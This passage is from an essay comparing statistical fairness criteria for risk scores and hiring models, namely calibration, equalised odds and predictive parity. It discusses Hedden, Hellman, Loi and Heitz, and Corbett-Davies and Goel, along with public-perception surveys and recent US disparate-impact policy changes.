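If needless detention is four times as bad as a wrong release, the cut-off is 0.8. If it is nine times as bad for black defendants, because it does more damage to them and their communities, the cut-off for black defendants should be 0.9. Long accepts separate cut-offs on these grounds because they reflect the harm and not the base rates. Long also accepts that a high false positive rate can add to the harm, since needless detentions may do more damage in a community that already has many of them. Long and a supporter of equalised odds could therefore both raise the cut-off for black defendants, though for different reasons and probably by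 different amounts.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel made a related argument in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They start from the principle that a decision-maker should treat equally risky people alike, which a single cut-off on accurate risk scores does. But the resulting error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on the cut-off, so they can differ between groups, or change, without anyone being treated differently.

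For example, suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. Of 100 defendants, 40 have a risk of 60% and 60 have a risk of 20%. The court detains the first 40, of whom 16 would not have reoffended, and releases the others, of whom 48 do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 16/64, or 25%. The police then start arresting people for minor offences and bring in 80 more defendants with a risk of 20%. The court releases all of them, and 64 do not reoffend. The false positive rate falls to 16/128, or 12.5%, even though the court has treated no one more leniently and the same 16 people are in jail needlessly.

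The example shows that a false positive rate is a poor measure of how a court treats people. But the example starts from given risk scores, and a score can be calibrated even if it leaves out information that would help one group. Suppose a lender scores applicants only by neighbourhood. In group a's neighbourhood, 80% of applicants would repay, and in group b's, 40% would. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are then perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves everyone in group a and no one in group b, so the true positive rates are 100% and 0%.

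Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this problem and do not regard calibration as sufficient for fairness. The problem resembles redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole districts. A developer could accidentally cause the same problem by fine-tuning a classifier on a representation that records little about group b. Checking calibration would not reveal it, but a large gap in true positive rates would at least lead an auditor to ask whether the lender could have used better information, such as each applicant's income.

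### The coins and the rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for a prediction to be fair. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) describes Hedden's supporting example, in which each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. People then go into one of two rooms, which stand for social groups and which the predictor ignores.

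Suppose room a has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room b has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. The table gives the results to expect on average.

| | Room a | Room b |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
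| Share of predicted heads that land heads | 75% | 60% |

The predictor satisfies calibration but violates demographic parity, equalised odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden argues that the predictor is perfectly fair and that a perfectly fair predictor cannot violate a condition that fairness requires, so the four violated criteria are not requirements of fairness.

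The logic is sound, and few people would say that the predictor is unfair to anyone in room b. But Hedden allows that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness, and does not claim the case proves that calibration is necessary for fairness. The argument is also mainly about predictions, and a fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision.

Viganò and colleagues reply that the case has little bearing on most uses of machine learning. The label on a coin is a fact about that coin, which anyone could check by tossing it many times. A court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly and count the offences, so it uses a risk score based on other people's records. They argue that people have a right, though not an absolute one, to be treated as individuals, and that predictions based on other people may violate it. Such predictions may therefore have to meet further conditions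 to be fair, including conditions on the harm caused by mistakes. Equalised odds could be one of these conditions, even if it is unnecessary for coins.

This reply shows a gap in Hedden's argument but doesn't show that equalised odds fills it. A right to be treated as an individual seems to count against all predictions from other people's data, whether or not the error rates match. In practice, the difference between coins and people matters more because Hedden's labels are exact in both rooms, whereas the scores of a model trained mostly on group a may be much less informative about group b. Group b's scores may then cluster in the middle, as in room b, because of the developer's choices and not because those people are inherently hard to predict.

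### Equal protection from mistakes

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman defends the importance of error rates. She argues that predictive parity and calibration mainly concern what to believe about a person, while fairness in these disputes mainly concerns what to do. Anyone who acts on uncertain predictions has to weigh false positives against false negatives. If the ratio of the two error rates differs between groups, this suggests that the decision-maker weighs the groups' interests differently.

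For COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants and half the false negative rate for white defendants. By Hellman's measure, the tool appears to favour needless detention over wrongful release for black defendants, and the reverse for white defendants. But the ratio also differs between Hedden's two rooms, at 3 in room a and 1 in room b, even though the predictor applies the same rule to everyone. A difference in the ratio can therefore arise without unfairness. This doesn't refute Hellman, who, as Hedden notes, treats such a difference as possible evidence of unfairness and doesn't claim that fairness requires equal ratios.

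Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that supports equal error rates more directly. They propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their group. Suppose the only thing that could justify detaining someone is that they would otherwise reoffend. Black and white defendants who would not reoffend should then face the same risk of detention, which means that false positive rates should be equal.

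The weak point is the assumption about what justifies detention. A court never knows who would reoffend, and it might justify detention by the risk shown by the evidence. People with equal risk would then deserve equal treatment, which would support a single cut-off on calibrated scores.

The principle can also support predictive parity. *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020) includes an argument that the right criterion depends on whether the decision or the outcome is the benefit, and on which of them justifies inequality. In detention, the decision is the harm and the outcome might justify it. When a clinic recommends an operation, however, the benefit patients care about is the outcome, recovery. If the recommendation justifies taking the risk, men and women who receive it should have the same chance of recovering.

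Long has a different objection to the idea of equal protection. Suppose an organiser knows which 150 people are short enough for a caving trip but has room for only 120. A fair lottery would give each of them, man or woman, a 20% chance of being left out. (Long writes 25%, apparently by mistake.) Equal false positive rates resemble this lottery, which may be why they seem fair. But a court doesn't know which people will not reoffend, so it can equalise their chances only by treating people with the same estimated risk differently.

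That is true of a judge deciding one case, but a legislature or developer choosing between two tools can learn from past records how often each would detain people who do not reoffend, without knowing who they will be. Much of the disagreement is about which of these viewpoints to take. Long compares two individuals with the same score, while supporters of equal error rates compare what a policy does to two groups of people who pose no danger.

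### Whether fairness requires calibration

Long defends calibration by arguing that a miscalibrated score has the same effect as an unjustified difference in cut-offs. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black defendants, and a court detained everyone with that score. The court would accept a 40% chance of a mistake for each black defendant but only a 20% chance for each white defendant. The argument assumes that needless detention is equally bad for everyone.

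Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that calibration is a fairness requirement for some uses but not others. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which roughly means that a practice must leave members of a social group worse off than others because of their membership. They describe one case in which unequal calibration does this and another in which it does not.

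In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that scores films by how likely they are to enjoy them. Enjoying a film is worth 1, disliking it −1, and not watching it 0. If the chance of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. Ann's scores are calibrated. If the films are spread evenly from p = 0 to p = 1, she gains 0.25 per film on average, the most possible. Bob's scores are wrong, as are other men's. If the service gives a score of 0.6 to a film he has a 30% chance of enjoying, he watches it and loses 0.4 on average.

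Equal error rates would not solve this. A system might wrongly recommend the same number of films to men and to women, but the men might have a 10% chance of enjoying theirs and the women a 40% chance. Each mistake would then leave the men worse off by 0.8 and the women by only 0.2. But a miscalibrated score does no harm as long as it stays on the correct side of 0.5. Loi and Heitz think this is unlikely to hold for every user, since people differ in what else they could do with their time.

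In the second case, a judge sees only whether a prisoner is rated high or low risk. The tool sets different cut-offs for men and women so that their error rates match. A high rating therefore means something different for each sex, as selection did for each group in the earlier example of 200 applicants. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person the judge keeps in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend then suffer the same harm on average, so neither group is worse off, and the lack of calibration is not unfair.

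This conclusion depends on whose harm we average. If the 200 people were prisoners, with reoffending as the positive outcome, the judge would wrongly keep in prison 10 of the 100 people in group a and 16 of the 100 in group b. Equalising the average harm across everyone in each group would require lowering group b's false positive rate from 20% to 12.5%, and equalised odds would no longer hold. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this alternative and say that calibration is not necessary under it either. They leave out harm to the victims of people the judge releases. Their two cases still show that an argument about one use of a score may not apply to another.

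### Hiring and detention

The film example suggests that calibration matters most when people read a score and act on it themselves. A hiring manager who sees scores for ten candidates also needs a score of 0.7 to mean the same thing for each. But when software turns the scores into a shortlist, applicants never see the scores. A qualified applicant cares about the chance of reaching the shortlist, which equal opportunity makes the same across groups. An applicant who is wrongly shortlisted loses little, so there is less reason to insist on equal false positive rates, although the employer bears a cost and another applicant may lose a place.

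Detention reverses these priorities, because a false positive takes away someone's liberty. The argument for equal protection is strongest here, but equality alone is not enough. Suppose courts had detained everyone whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They could have equalised the false positive rates by lowering the cut-off for white defendants, but this would have needlessly detained about 320 more of them without helping any black defendant. Raising the cut-off for black defendants to match the white rate would instead have spared about 380 people, but would also have released more people who were later arrested.

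The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which depend on how others are treated, from non-comparative ones. Someone jailed for no good reason has a non-comparative complaint, and jailing more people from another group does not address it. A court therefore needs to limit the false positive rate itself as well as the gap between groups. Long thinks that abolishing most pretrial detention would probably be fairer than adjusting it.

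Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, propose keeping several conflicting criteria instead of choosing one for each use. They argue that each criterion expresses values that some people hold, and that dropping it leaves those people unrepresented. They recommend reporting all the measures and agreeing on how large a violation of each is acceptable. This is useful for an audit because a report that shows only one gap can hide the others. But an employer still has to set a cut-off, and when base rates differ widely, it must accept a large violation of at least one criterion. Setting the limits therefore raises the same moral question of which criterion to favour.

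### What people prefer

Surveys have not found agreement on a criterion. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause asked members of the public to choose between hypothetical algorithms in two scenarios, one about criminal risk and the other about a medical prediction. Each new question depended on the participant's earlier answers. Demographic parity matched people's choices best in both scenarios, even when the researchers explained the more complicated criteria.

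Galen Harrison and colleagues got a different result in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020). They showed 502 online workers two models for deciding on bail, each of which equalised one property across racial groups and let another vary. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but for every trade-off a sizeable minority strongly preferred the other option. The two studies offered different options, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that people's answers depend a good deal on what they are asked to compare.

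Wording is a particular problem because participants who agree with the same phrase may have different criteria in mind. Long points out that "equal rates of people inaccurately predicted as high risk" could describe two opposing criteria, one concerning the share of high-risk predictions that are wrong and the other the share of harmless people who are rated high risk. Culture may matter too. Dai and Xiao cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour reward in proportion to contribution, while people from collectivist cultures put more weight on equality and need.

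Even a large and careful survey could not settle which criterion is morally right. Fairness criteria are supposed to protect people whom a majority might be willing to treat badly, so majority approval cannot show that a policy treats them fairly. Most participants also have nothing at stake in the decision. Surveys are still worth running, because a court or an employer can learn from them which explanations people will understand and which policies they will accept.

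### The law in the United States

American employment law has mostly compared selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring procedure may have an adverse impact if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. The rule is a loose form of demographic parity. The model in the example of 200 applicants selects 50% of group a and 32% of group b, a ratio of 0.64, so it fails the rule even though it meets equalised odds exactly. A perfect model, which selects 50% and 20%, also fails, with a lower ratio of 0.4.

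Failing the rule can support a claim of disparate impact, but does not by itself break the law. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group disproportionately without good reason. The employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business need, and the person suing can then try to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A perfect model would give the employer an excellent defence, but an ordinary one might not if a developer could have trained an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in selection rates.

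Equalising error rates with a separate cut-off for each group carries the opposite risk, because it may count as treating people unequally on purpose. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests, and a screening model may well count as such a test. Fine-tuning for equalised odds avoids explicit group cut-offs if the finished model does not use the group, but it is not certain to be lawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that, fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, refused to promote white firefighters who had passed a test. Designing a model before anyone applies is different from discarding test results afterwards, but a court might still ask why the developer used racial data.

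Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The office said that liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that an employer need show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any model that predicts job performance better than chance would meet that standard.

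The Federal Trade Commission changed its policy on disparate impact in August 2026, according to *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026). The commission argued that disparate impact cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

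None of these steps repeals the Civil Rights Act, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions do not bind the courts, so workers can still sue. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the act's disparate-impact provisions cover AI hiring tools. Burrows says that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. An employer needs reliable records of how well people did the job to check this.
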